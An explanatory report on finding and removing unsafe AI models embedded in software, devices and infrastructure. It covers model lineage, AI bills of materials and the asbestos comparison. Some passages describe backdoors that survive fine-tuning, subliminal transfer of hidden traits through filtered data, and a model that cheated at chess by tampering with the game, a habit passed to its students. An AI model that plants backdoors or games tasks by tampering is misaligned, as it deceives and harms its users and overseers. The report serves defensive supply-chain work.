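# Finding and removing unsafe AI models embedded in software, devices and infrastructure

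## How AI models become embedded, and why they are compared with asbestos

An embedded AI model works inside another product or system, whether or not users know it is there. Phone keyboards, web browsers, hospital scanners and customer-service software can all contain one, and usually nobody needs to know which model a product uses. But when researchers or a government find a fault in a model or a family of related models, someone has to work out which products contain it, whether to remove it, and how to confirm that it is gone. Building owners have had a similar problem with asbestos, and technology writers have compared the two since 2019.

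### Models, weights and dependencies

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on a long list of numbers, called weights, rather than on rules written by a programmer. During training, a computer repeatedly runs the model on examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. A small model that recognises objects in photographs may have a few million weights, and a large language model may have hundreds of billions. The trained model is stored as one or more files, which anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run. However, an engineer cannot tell by reading the weights what the model will do with an unusual input.

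A hosted model runs on its provider's servers. The provider keeps the model file, and customers send text or images over a network and receive the output. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, so anyone can download it and run it without involving the developer further.

*Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) defines a software dependency as a relationship in which one component relies on another to function correctly. The familiar kind is a library, a package of ready-made code for a common task such as reading dates or drawing charts. Programmers normally list their libraries in a manifest, a text file that an installer reads to fetch them. Those libraries need libraries of their own, so a system accumulates transitive dependencies, components it contains only because another component needs them.

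A model can be a dependency too, but developers often add it in a different way. One line of code that names a model is enough to download its weights from Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models, when the program runs. The manifest will list the library that downloads the weights, but it does not have to list the model.

### Five ways in, from the most visible to the least

A direct call to a hosted model is the easiest case to spot in an application's code. The code contains the address of a provider's server, sends a request there and shows the user the response. For example, *LLMAID* (Liu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) used an automated tool to take apart Copy.ai, an Android app that drafts emails, and found OpenAI's client library inside. The app's store description, reproduced in the paper, mentions "advanced language models" but not OpenAI, so a customer could not tell from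 it which provider the app calls.

A company whose staff write their emails in Copy.ai depends on OpenAI's model through a supplier's product, even though the company's own software never calls OpenAI, it may have no contract with OpenAI, and its purchasing records show only an email app. Such calls can be hard to detect. In some of the apps that Liu and colleagues checked by hand, developers had put the call to OpenAI in a native library, a block of compiled machine code, where an older detection tool missed it. If a supplier instead routes each request through its own server, which then calls the model, the app on the phone may hold no trace of the model's provider.

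An application can also run a model itself from downloaded weights. Yasmin and colleagues found that Lama-cleaner, an open-source program for repairing and retouching images, uses several variants of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, at different stages of its work. No provider receives a request, and once the weights are on the machine, the program can run without a network connection. Whoever trained the model has no list of the machines that hold it.

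Phones, browsers and operating systems can come with a model, which gives the owner less say over whether to have it. In May 2026 the computer scientist Alexander Hanff reported that Google's Chrome browser was downloading a file of about 4 gigabytes, called weights.bin, without asking. The file holds Gemini Nano, a small language model that Chrome uses for writing help and for detecting scams. Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* reports that the file was on one Mac, in a folder that the system normally hides, and came back within minutes after the reporter deleted the folder. A second Mac did not have the file until shortly after a browser update, and a colleague's laptop did not have it at all. Google replied that it had offered the model in Chrome since 2024 and had begun adding a switch to remove it in February 2026. Because the file is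 unevenly distributed, knowing that a computer runs Chrome is not enough to tell whether it holds Gemini Nano.

The least visible models are in firmware, the software stored in a machine to operate it. Medical equipment is the best-documented area because regulators have to approve it. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) distinguishes software that is itself a medical device, such as a program that reads scans on an ordinary computer, from software integral to a piece of hardware. AuntMinnie's *GE Healthcare tops FDA AI device list* names some hardware products, including GE's Critical Care Suite 2.0 for mobile X-ray units and its Voluson 22 ultrasound system. But a product name and an approval number do not show whether the model's weights are stored in the scanner or on a computer beside it, so a hospital would have to ask the manufacturer.

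### How common embedded models are

No single count covers all five routes. The recent ones each cover a slice, and each depends heavily on how the researchers searched.

Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026) carried out the largest search of source code, described in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*. In June and July 2025, they searched GitHub, the main public site for sharing code, for 355 patterns they had compiled of code that loads a downloaded model. They found 730,891 candidate files in 239,586 repositories (a repository is roughly one project). They kept only Python projects with some popularity and recent activity, which left 10,260. They read a sample of 383 matching files by hand, and 73 (19%) were false hits, such as a pattern inside a comment or a similarly named function from an unrelated package. To exclude such cases, they traced the code in the remaining projects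 to named models on Hugging Face, which confirmed 4,067 repositories using 3,018 different models.

Most of the drop from 239,586 to 4,067 comes from filtering for popularity and activity, so the smaller figure is a conservative minimum for public code. Neither figure includes companies' private code or programs that call a hosted model.

Banyongrakkul and colleagues also followed 310 of the projects from release to release after each adopted its first model. Across 2,814 pairs of consecutive releases, the models changed in 406, about one in seven. Ordinary libraries changed three times as often. When models did change, developers mostly added new ones and kept the old ones, and sometimes they added a model only to test another. These were active, well-run projects, so models in neglected software probably change even less often.

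Few developers document the AI models they put into software. Yasmin and colleagues examined 401 projects from an older collection and found that 58.9% named their models only in the source code. Another 21.2% declared all their models outside the code, such as in a configuration file or the project's introductory notes. Only 47 projects (12%) specified a version. Slightly more than half used more than one model, and those projects were less likely to have a complete list.

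Phone apps are harder to measure because the researcher has only the finished product. Liu and colleagues' tool unpacks an Android app, extracts the names of its packages, functions, web addresses and model files, and asks a language model whether each one is related to AI. They ran it on 3,819 apps released between 2019 and 2023 and found AI components in 1,366. An older tool that matches keywords found them in 603 of the same apps. Of 86 apps that only the new tool had flagged, a manual check confirmed AI components in 83, so most of the difference reflects AI that the older tool missed.

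Liu and colleagues chose 3,819 apps whose store descriptions suggested AI, and their tool found AI in 1,366 of them, so the proportion does not show how common AI is in apps generally. The tool found no AI in the other 2,453. Some of these may have advertised AI they did not have, some may contain AI code whose developers had scrambled the names, and some may use AI that runs on the developer's server, where inspecting the app cannot detect it. The tool also detects only that an app contains AI, not which model it uses. More than half the components it found concerned computer vision, mostly everyday tasks such as detecting objects or recognising text, rather than large language models.

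The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps an official list of AI-enabled medical devices. The agency authorised ten in the first ten years after 1995 and 253 in 2024 alone, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. By September 2026 the list had reached 1,614 devices, none of which used generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). Each entry is a product that a company may sell, so the number of machines in hospitals is far larger, and the list does not give it. The list is also incomplete. The FDA compiles it mainly by searching for AI-related terms in the published summaries of devices it has already authorised, and in its *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* it asks manufacturers to put better information in those summaries to make the devices easier to find.

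### Asbestos

Asbestos is a group of fibrous minerals that resist heat, fire and most chemicals. Twentieth-century builders had good reasons to use it. It was cheap and mixed well into cement, insulation, plaster and floor tiles. An asbestos coating kept a steel frame from buckling in a fire, and asbestos insulation kept boilers and steam pipes safe to stand near.

The fibres also scar the lungs and cause lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest and abdomen. These diseases usually appear decades after someone inhales the fibres. Doctors had documented lung disease among asbestos workers by 1930, but asbestos use kept growing for decades, and Britain did not ban the last type until 1999. Bans on new use do not remove asbestos already installed, and millions of buildings still contain it, many with no reliable record of where. Owners deliberately leave much of it in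 place, under rules about surveys and upkeep, because intact asbestos sheds few fibres and careless removal releases many.

### Zittrain's comparison and Doctorow's

Jonathan Zittrain, a professor at Harvard Law School, made the comparison in a 2019 talk at Harvard Medical School. "I think of machine learning kind of as asbestos," he said, as Pearson reports in *Some experts are seriously wary of AI in healthcare*. He said that it turns up everywhere although "at no point did you explicitly install it", and that its bad effects may become clear only when it is too hard to remove. In 2020 he likened AI in health care, if done wrong, to asbestos, which Americans put into buildings for decades before its widespread harm was apparent, according to an article quoted by the Berkman Klein Center, the Harvard research centre that he directed.

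Zittrain explains the remark in a longer essay, *Intellectual Debt*, a version of which *The New Yorker* ran in July 2019. He starts with drugs that work although nobody knows how, such as aspirin, which went on sale long before anyone could explain it. He calls having an answer without an explanation intellectual debt, and argues that machine learning is adding to it across every field at once. When a model is right nearly all the time, people are tempted to build it into larger systems, "like the asbestos of yesteryear", and then forget about it. Meanwhile its training data becomes outdated, and the people who used to make the same judgements, and could have checked it, move on to other work.

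Since 2025, the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow has used the asbestos comparison for a different problem. Futurism's *Cory Doctorow Says the AI Industry Is About to Collapse* quotes his argument that salesmen persuade employers to replace staff with AI that cannot do their jobs. When the investment bubble bursts, he argues, the companies will shut off their models and nobody will be left to do the work. In *Code is a liability (not an asset)*, Doctorow (2026) narrows the argument to programming. He argues that AI writes code far faster than people can review it, and that the code works at first but works poorly when the systems around it change. He predicts that "digital asbestos removal" will employ people for generations.

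The two comparisons imply searching for different things. In Doctorow's 2026 essay, the asbestos is code that a model wrote, which remains after the model is gone, so a search for embedded models would not find it. In his 2025 version, the damage comes from the model's disappearance, which is a poor match for asbestos. His forecast also depends on AI doing the job badly, so it weakens as models improve. Zittrain's also applies to models that perform well, since people install those and stop thinking about them. Zittrain's comparison is therefore the one to test for the problem of finding and removing a faulty model.

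### The argument, premise by premise

Put as premises, Zittrain's case runs roughly as follows.

1. Models spread into systems without the people responsible for those systems ever deciding to install them.
2. The harm a model does may show only long after it has gone in.
3. By that time, taking it out is hard.

Therefore people should record now where the models are.

The claim about unplanned spread holds up well if "the people responsible" means the owners of the finished system. A developer wrote the line that loads the model, and Google decided to put Gemini Nano in Chrome, but the laptop's owner made neither decision. Asbestos stays in the wall even if the company that made it no longer exists, whereas a hosted model stops working in every product that calls it, directly or through a supplier, once its provider refuses the requests. The provider can therefore stop the model without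 anyone having to find each product that uses it. However, owners who did not know about the model could not prepare for losing it, so Doctorow's worry about models going dark has some force. Providers cannot remotely switch off models whose weights have been downloaded.

The evidence on late harm is more mixed. Software faults can show very quickly rather than after decades. Zittrain describes how a Royal Bank of Scotland update to its payment software in mid-2012 left millions of customers unable to withdraw cash or make payments, and the repair took days. Other faults cause harm only when something triggers them. Doctorow points to the year 2000 problem and to the date in 2038 when older 32-bit Unix systems will run out of seconds to count. Engineers could see both dates coming and test for them. Zittrain also gives an example that is harder to foresee. Students at MIT altered the pixels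 of a cat photograph so slightly that it looked unchanged to a person, but Google's image recognition software identified it as guacamole with complete confidence. A model can pass every ordinary test and still have a weakness like this, which may go unnoticed until somebody looks for it.

Asbestos and faulty AI models can both cause harm late, but in different ways. Asbestos disease develops slowly because of how the body responds, and it affects people one at a time. A latent fault in a model has no effect until a particular input triggers it, and the same input can then trigger it in every identical copy on the same day.

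Zittrain illustrates the difficulty of removal with banks, whose core systems still run on COBOL, a programming language from around 1960. So many newer systems depend on them that replacing them has cost some banks hundreds of millions of dollars. This is a fair warning about models that other components rely on, but it overlooks that suppliers, unlike asbestos contractors, can often do replacements remotely. Google, for example, can add a removal switch to Chrome through an update. This works only where somebody controls an update channel, and even then it may not be quick. The Congressional Research Service notes that a manufacturer that changes an authorised medical device generally has to make a new submission to the FDA, unless the agency has already accepted a plan covering that change.

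Copying could make an unsafe AI model harder to remove than asbestos. Once asbestos mining and manufacturing stop, the amount in the world's buildings can only fall. But anyone with a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost, even after a warning, so the number of copies could keep rising during the removal.

Zittrain's conclusion holds up better than the asbestos analogy, but it relies on an unstated premise that a record made at installation is cheaper and more reliable than a later search. The measurements support the claim about reliability. When two tools searched the same 3,819 apps, one found more than twice as many containing AI as the other, whereas a developer who adds a model knows its name and can write it down for free. Zittrain wanted records for a slightly different purpose, though. He wanted society to keep a balance sheet of its unexplained answers, much as a city's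 building department makes renovation plans public, so that researchers would know which models most needed explaining. For that, it may be enough to know that a hospital relies on a model to read its X-rays. To remove a faulty model, the hospital also needs the model's name and version, and 88% of the projects that Yasmin and colleagues examined did not specify a version anywhere.

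## Which models belong to the unsafe class

Anyone searching for unsafe models needs a rule for deciding whether each model they find counts as unsafe. Naming a known unsafe model is not enough, because it can be unclear which related models to include. Nvidia's Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, for example, is a small model whose documentation lists DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as its parent. DeepSeek made that parent by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models further on text written by R1, a larger DeepSeek model. The Nvidia model's weights therefore descend from Alibaba's, and part of the training text came from R1. If researchers found R1 unsafe, a team told to remove "R1 and everything based on it" could reasonably include the Nvidia model or leave it out. Even specialists can get the Nvidia model's origins wrong. Ritch (2026), in *Spanner*, noticed that a published benchmark of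 related models seems to list the wrong Qwen model as its ancestor.

### The legal definition of asbestos, and Libby

US workplace rules define asbestos by listing six minerals: chrysotile, amosite, crocidolite, and the fibrous forms of tremolite, anthophyllite and actinolite. A building material counts as asbestos-containing if these minerals make up more than 1% of it. An inspector can send a piece of ceiling to a laboratory for testing, and a second laboratory would usually get the same result.

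The asbestos list and the 1% threshold don't mark where harm begins. Regulators based the list on the minerals that industry used. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted the 1% figure in 1973, partly because laboratories then could not reliably measure less. In 2004 the EPA warned its own staff that soil containing far less than 1% asbestos can release dangerous amounts of fibre.

Both weaknesses appeared in Libby, Montana, where a mine produced vermiculite until 1990. Vermiculite is a mineral that expands into light grains when heated, and builders poured it into attics as insulation. The ore contained harmful fibres, and hundreds of miners and residents died of asbestos-related diseases. US Geological Survey geologists found that most of the fibres were winchite and richterite, which are not on the list. A smaller share was tremolite, a listed mineral. The standard test can also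 find less than 1% asbestos in the insulation. Libby supplied most of the vermiculite sold in the United States, so the EPA now advises homeowners to assume that any vermiculite in the attic is contaminated.

The asbestos list is useful because it settles most cases consistently and with little effort. Libby showed that someone also needs the power to act on hazards the list omits. Dealing with unsafe models would require both a list and that power, and the list would go out of date faster than the asbestos one because anyone can make a new model from an old one.

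### Six definitions, from one file to one supplier

The narrowest definition covers one exact file. A program can find copies on other machines by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from every byte of a file. This almost never includes a model wrongly, but it misses the same weights saved in a different format. The definition suits faults in the file itself rather than in the weights. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) studied 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security scanner had flagged. One reason for a flag is the older file format pickle, which can run hidden code when someone loads the model. Saving the weights in the newer SafeTensors format removes that danger. Developers had made 24 models by fine-tuning one flagged text classifier, or training it further on new examples, and four of the 24 had moved to SafeTensors. For this fault,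 a definition that covered all derivatives would wrongly include those four.

A definition by named version, such as "Llama 3.1 8B Instruct", also covers copies in other formats if they keep the name, but it misses renamed copies. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) recounts how critics showed in June 2024 that a project called Llama3-V was largely a copy of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. A search for "MiniCPM" would not have found it. The definition can also wrongly include a corrected model, if the provider fixed the weights without changing the name.

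The next broadest class covers a base model and all its derivatives. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if its makers trained another model's weights further, compressed them or merged them with others. Using the same architecture or code does not count. A wider definition of derivative adds models trained on another model's outputs, which need not inherit any weights. Both definitions wrongly include derivatives whose later training removed the fault and miss models that acquired the same fault independently.

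Some of those independent cases come from shared training data. Alibaba released Qwen1.5 in several sizes, each as its own base model, so a family tree based on weights puts the 0.5-billion and 1.8-billion versions in separate families. If poisoned documents in the training data caused the fault, both sizes could have it. Defining the class by training data would include both, but also models that saw the documents and learned nothing harmful from them. This definition is also hard to apply, because weights don't reliably show whether models shared data. Ritch compared two copies of a small model, Pythia-410M, that started out identical and trained on nearly the same text. By the end, their weights were almost as far apart as those of unrelated models, so only the developer's records would reveal the connection.

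Defining the class by training method would make it even wider. The weakness that made Google's software classify a cat as guacamole affects image recognition models in general, so this definition would include most of them, even those with added protections. It would also miss models that have the weakness but were trained differently. The definition is useful for choosing which models to test but too broad for choosing which to remove.

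Finally, an order can cover everything from one supplier, as the Pentagon's did with Anthropic in 2026. Such an order includes the supplier's safe models but misses derivatives that other companies have made from its open-weight models. It makes sense when the objection is to the supplier itself. It can also make sense when checking each item would cost more than giving it up, which is similar to the EPA's reasoning about attic vermiculite.

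The right definition of the unsafe class depends on how the fault got into the model. Searchers need to know whether the cause lies in the file, the weights, the data or the method, so a safety finding that reports only that one model misbehaved is not enough. Until someone has identified the cause, any boundary of the class is provisional.

### How many derivatives there are, and how many name their parents

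Many faults are in a model's weights, so the natural starting point is to define the unsafe class as the base model and all its derivatives. Searchers need a family tree to identify those derivatives. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reconstructs such trees from the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. IBM's Granite 3.1, which has a medium-sized family, had 146 derivatives over five generations, only 18 of them made directly from IBM's model. A few families went nearly 40 generations deep.

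These trees contain only the links that uploaders declared. Hugging Face has a field for the parent model, but filling it in is optional and nobody checks the entries. *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined all 2,751,212 model repositories on the site in March 2026 and found usable information about the parent in only 25.8%. Popular models were better documented, but 54.3% of the most downloaded fifth still lacked this information. Some models have no parent to declare, but probably few, since *TensorDex* classes 99.6% of the site's models as fine-tuned.

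When a derivative doesn't name its parent, searchers also can't use declarations to trace the models derived from it back to the original. If half of all derivatives named their parent, independently of one another, searchers could trace only one in eight third-generation derivatives to the original, because all three links must be declared.

Uploaders may also name the wrong parent model. Ritch used weights to audit a set of open models on Hugging Face and found several whose parents may have been misattributed. Searchers can therefore use a declared parent to decide where to look first, but they should check it before relying on it to clear a model.

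Researchers can infer some of the missing information. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, studied 317,133 language models with known parents and found that more than half had no label for the method used to derive them, such as fine-tuning or merging. They trained a program to predict the method from each model's configuration file and tags. This raised the number of chains of derivation with every method labelled from 31,795 to 131,788. The added labels are predictions, so they are better for choosing which models to investigate than for proving that a model belongs to the unsafe class.

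Warnings would probably also get lost as developers build new models from existing ones. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's documentation is on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of derivatives have documentation containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". In 15% of 320,065 pairs of parent and derivative, the two had different licences. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include its terms, but when Gemma's derivatives change licence, they most often switch to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such rule. Developers who drop terms they are legally bound to pass on may well drop a safety notice too.

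### Backdoors and merged models

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. A fine-tuned copy of a backdoored model has a new name and a new hash, but it may still have the backdoor. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports a backdoor that still worked about 40% of the time after the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles. The model sorted 91.55% of the articles correctly, against 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean base, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor. Derivatives can also inherit weaknesses that were less deliberate. Prompts designed to make a base model misbehave work better on its derivatives than on unrelated models, according to research cited in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026).

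Derivatives should therefore count as unsafe until somebody shows otherwise. But the drop to 40% means that fine-tuning can weaken a fault, and enough of it might remove the fault. An owner who wants to keep a derivative needs to prove that the fault is gone, which is difficult if nobody knows the trigger.

Developers merge models by combining the weights of several parent models, often as a weighted average, to get the skills of all of them in one. If one parent is unsafe, its share of the weights, say 10%, does not predict the hazard of the merged model. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes merges that may spread a parent's backdoor, merges that average it away, and merges that behave unsafely although none of their parents did. A threshold based on the unsafe parent's share, like the 1% rule for asbestos, would be easy to write and might even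 be enforceable, since Bin Adil and Aamir recovered the proportions of one published merge to within about 0.01 from samples of its weights. But a better threshold would be based on how often the merged model shows the fault, though this again requires a test that can trigger it.

Merging also makes "related to an unsafe model" useless as a definition. Laufer and colleagues expect that if merges become common enough, nearly every model on Hugging Face could belong to one connected family. The class has to be traced in one direction, from an unsafe model to its descendants. Otherwise a single unsafe merged model would bring its safe parents, and everything made from them, into the class.

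### Models trained on an unsafe model's outputs

Developers often make a smaller or cheaper model by distillation, which means training a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" model. The student learns what those outputs show, so if the teacher gives dangerous medical advice, the student may too. Careful developers might therefore filter out the bad answers and assume the rest are safe.

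In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed that filtering a model's training data may not stop it from acquiring traits of the model that generated the data. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the answers that consisted entirely of correctly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a student model on them. The student had started as the same model as the teacher, but without the owl prompt. Asked for its favourite animal, it named the owl more than 60% of the time, against 12% before the training. Students trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher did not show the same shift. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning and found that a teacher's malicious tendencies could also pass to a student through filtered numbers.

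The effect seems to depend on a shared starting point. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that in the original experiments the love of owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason, proving that if a student and a teacher start with the same weights, one small enough training step towards the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher's trait, whatever the outputs are about. The proof covers a single step under ideal conditions, so how far real training carries the trait has to be measured.

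Later results vary widely. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) replicated the animal experiment and then tested other preferences. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, against 0.06% for the control. But some students became less likely to name the teacher's animal, and Ministral 8B, from the French company Mistral, showed almost no effect. For one animal, the panda, they also trained a simple classifier to tell the teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.50, so a company inspecting its training data would have had little to notice.

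Nief, Fu and colleagues argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that the effect is fragile. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of additional weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. In their experiments, subliminal learning appeared at some sizes of that set but not at others, and it disappeared when they retrained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions placed before the question. One student named the wolf about 50% of the time under the instructions used in its training, but 13% of the time without them, close to the 9% measured before training.

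Dubiński and colleagues have since shown that more worrying traits can pass the same way. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student that saw only the teacher's number sequences answered 23.5% of prompts with women's names in French, and none of the prompts with men's names. Another teacher cheated at computer chess by tampering with the game, and its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. The traits were always weaker in the students than in their teachers. All the students used LoRA, so these results do not resolve Nief and colleagues' objection about full retraining.

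A student model can pick up a hidden trait without training on the teacher's text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used a model with a hidden trait only to score the student's answers, and the trait reached the student in 17 of 48 versions of the experiment. Many companies use one model to score another during training, and they may not think of the scoring model as a parent.

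In deciding which student models belong to an unsafe class, the most important factor is whether they share a base model with the unsafe one. Suppose a company fine-tunes a popular base model, the result turns out to be unsafe, and other developers have already trained students on its outputs. Students built on the same base model should count as unsafe until tested, even if their developers filtered the training data. Students built on a different base are at less risk of hidden transfer, but they may still have copied any harmful behavior visible in the outputs. A hidden fault in DeepSeek's R1 would therefore probably not have reached the Nvidia model, whose weights came from Qwen, though a habit visible in R1's outputs could have. Distillation leaves no reliable trace in the weights, so searchers would depend on developers' records to find the students.

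### Software that an unsafe model wrote

A program written by an AI model, like the code in Doctorow's comparison, outlasts the model and contains none of its weights. If certain prompts make the model misbehave, the program does not inherit that fault. But if the model writes insecure code or deliberately plants weaknesses, the program may be more dangerous than the model, and deleting the model does not fix the program.

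Programs written with an unsafe model's help need a separate list, because finding and fixing them is different work from finding and removing the model. Searchers would look through a project's history for changes made with the model during the affected period, and programmers would review those changes as they would any suspect code. Stored training data needs similar treatment. A company could remove every copy of an unsafe model and still pass the fault to its next model by training it on saved text that the unsafe model wrote.

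### Why models have no equivalent of CVE numbers

For ordinary software, companies can learn much of what to search for from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list that gives each known flaw its own number. CVE-2024-3660, for example, is a flaw in Keras, a library for building and loading AI models. It let a model file run hidden code in versions before 2.13, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025). Security databases link CVE numbers to standard product names and versions, so a company with a list of its software can check for the flaw automatically and then upgrade.

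That flaw is in the software around the model. Flaws in models themselves fit the system badly. A library usually keeps its name and version number wherever people install it, but a fine-tuned model gets a new name, often without any mention of the model it was based on. It can also be unclear whether a model has the flaw. A version of Keras either contains the faulty code or does not, whereas a model may give a harmful answer to three prompts in a thousand. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI flaws, makes this point and adds that one flaw can affect models from several providers, which makes it harder to decide who should respond.

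There is often no corrected version of an unsafe model to recommend. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) examined a sample of 753 security discussions from AI projects and recorded 164 mentions of problems with models' inputs and outputs, but only 33 of solutions. In the full collection of 312,868 discussions, 320 referred to a CVE number. That count overstates how many vulnerabilities lack a CVE number, because many of the discussions concern crashes and compatibility problems that would never qualify for one.

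The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) gives AI flaws their own ID numbers, but it had only 40 public entries, all from 2022 and 2023, when *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) described it. *FLARE-AI* proposes a standard, machine-readable report that someone who finds a flaw could send to every affected provider. *TAIBOM* (2025) proposes digitally signing a system's weights, code and settings separately and recording how they fit together, so that when a library gets a CVE number, the system's owner could trace which models depended on it.

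None of these proposals settles which derivatives a flaw covers. An entry would have to give the hashes of the known unsafe files and state which kinds of derivative count as unsafe until tested, if it were to do for models what a CVE entry does for Keras. It would also need a test, with a pass mark, that owners could use to clear a derivative. Because new derivatives would keep appearing, somebody would have to maintain the entry for as long as people used them.

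## Bills of materials as records kept before a fault is known

A public entry for an unsafe model would help only owners who could check it against a record of what they run. Many suppliers of ordinary software already provide such a record, sometimes because the law requires it. This record, called a software bill of materials (SBOM), is a machine-readable list of the software's components. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is an SBOM extended to models, datasets and their origins. The supplier usually generates the list when it releases a product, before anyone knows which component will turn out to be faulty.

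### What an SBOM contains

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner agencies published the current baseline, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, in July 2026. It lists 17 data fields that an SBOM should contain. Nine describe the SBOM itself, including who wrote it, when, with which tool, and whether they worked from source code or from the finished program. The other eight describe each component: its name, producer, version, licence, identifiers, hash, hash algorithm, and relationship to other components.

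People write the same package name in different ways, so standard identifiers are needed to make automatic searching possible. One common kind, the package URL, puts a package's source, name and version in a single line. For example, pkg:pypi/keras@2.12.0 means version 2.12.0 of Keras from the main public collection of Python packages. A program can compare thousands of these lines with a list of faulty versions in seconds. Most SBOMs use either the SPDX or the CycloneDX file format.

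Under the 2021 version of the guidance, a complete list needed to include only the components that a product uses directly. CISA now asks for transitive dependencies too, at any depth. If a field is empty, the author should state whether the information is unknown or withheld.

### One advisory, step by step

In a hypothetical example, a hospital buys LetterWell, a program that drafts discharge letters from doctors' notes. LetterWell's software bill of materials (SBOM) has four entries.

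| Component | Version | Included in |
|---|---|---|
| LetterWell, the product | 5.2 | (none) |
| scribe-core, which turns notes into text | 2.0 | LetterWell |
| modelread, a library that loads model files | 3.1 | scribe-core |
| discharge-writer, a language model | 1.4 | scribe-core |

Suppose researchers discover that modelread can run hidden code in versions before 3.2.

1. The library's maintainers publish an advisory with a CVE number, the library's identifier and the affected versions.
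2. The hospital keeps the SBOMs for all its software in one database. A program compares the advisory's identifier with every entry and finds a match in LetterWell's list.
3. The program follows the "included in" links, known as the dependency graph, from modelread to scribe-core to LetterWell. The hospital never chose modelread, but it now knows which product contains the library and which supplier to ask.
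4. LetterWell's supplier issues a statement in a standard form called Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX). It gives the product one of four statuses: affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. The supplier might choose "not affected" if LetterWell never uses the faulty part of modelread.
5. If the product is affected, the hospital tells whoever is responsible for it, perhaps the head of medical records, who decides whether to stop using it until an update arrives.

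For the last step, the hospital needs its own record of which computers run LetterWell and who is in charge of them, because an SBOM describes only the product.

Suppose the fault is in a model instead. The supplier made discharge-writer by fine-tuning an open-weight model called Tern-8B, and researchers find a backdoor in Tern-8B. The hospital searches its database for "Tern-8B" and finds nothing, because the SBOM lists only discharge-writer. Searching for Tern-8B's hash fails too, because fine-tuning changed the weights. The search would succeed only if the entry for discharge-writer also listed its parent model.

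The supplier's statement would also be harder to write. A programmer can clear LetterWell of the library flaw by checking that the product never calls the faulty code. To clear it of the backdoor, the supplier has to show that fine-tuning removed the backdoor, possibly without knowing the trigger. "Under investigation" could be the only honest status for weeks. If discharge-writer has the backdoor, the supplier may have to train a replacement from a different base model.

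### What happened with Log4j

The best-known case for software bills of materials (SBOMs) is Log4j, a free Java library that programs use to record their activity. In December 2021 its developers disclosed a flaw, known as Log4Shell, that let an attacker take over a server by getting it to record a particular line of text. Google's open-source team counted 35,863 affected packages in Maven Central, the main public collection of Java packages, or more than 8% of the total. Within days it cut the count to about 17,000, or 4%, because the flaw's CVE entry now made clear that only one part of Log4j was affected. Even though Log4j had clear names and version numbers, the number of affected packages depended on which parts of the library were counted as flawed.

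Most developers of the affected packages had not added Log4j themselves. In more than 80% of the packages in Google's first count, the flaw was more than one level down the dependency chain, and in most of them it was five levels down. The 2021 guidance asked only for a list of direct dependencies, which would have left out Log4j in these packages.

One US cabinet department told the Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel, that it had spent 33,000 hours responding to Log4Shell, or about 16 years of one person's work. CISA argues that organisations with SBOMs respond much faster to a new flaw. That is plausible, but the department's figure does not show how much faster, because it covers the whole response rather than just the search, and there was no similar department with complete SBOMs to compare.

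A list also does not make anyone act on it. According to Sonatype, the company that runs Maven Central, about 13% of Log4j downloads in 2025 were still vulnerable versions, even though free fixed versions had been available for four years.

### Where the AI formats record a model's parents

The CycloneDX reference lists a component type for machine-learning models, alongside types for firmware and hardware devices. CycloneDX records a model's origin in a section called "pedigree". *AI models and model cards*, also from CycloneDX, gives the example of a text-to-speech model with one ancestor, base-phoneme-model 0.9.0, and a link to that ancestor's file. A search program could follow such links from parent to grandparent.

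According to the documentation for SBoM, a tool that writes CycloneDX files, the pedigree section can also list a component's descendants, and variants whose exact relation to the component is unknown. The variants field would suit a model that closely resembles another for reasons its makers have not explained. A separate model card gives the model's task, architecture and training datasets.

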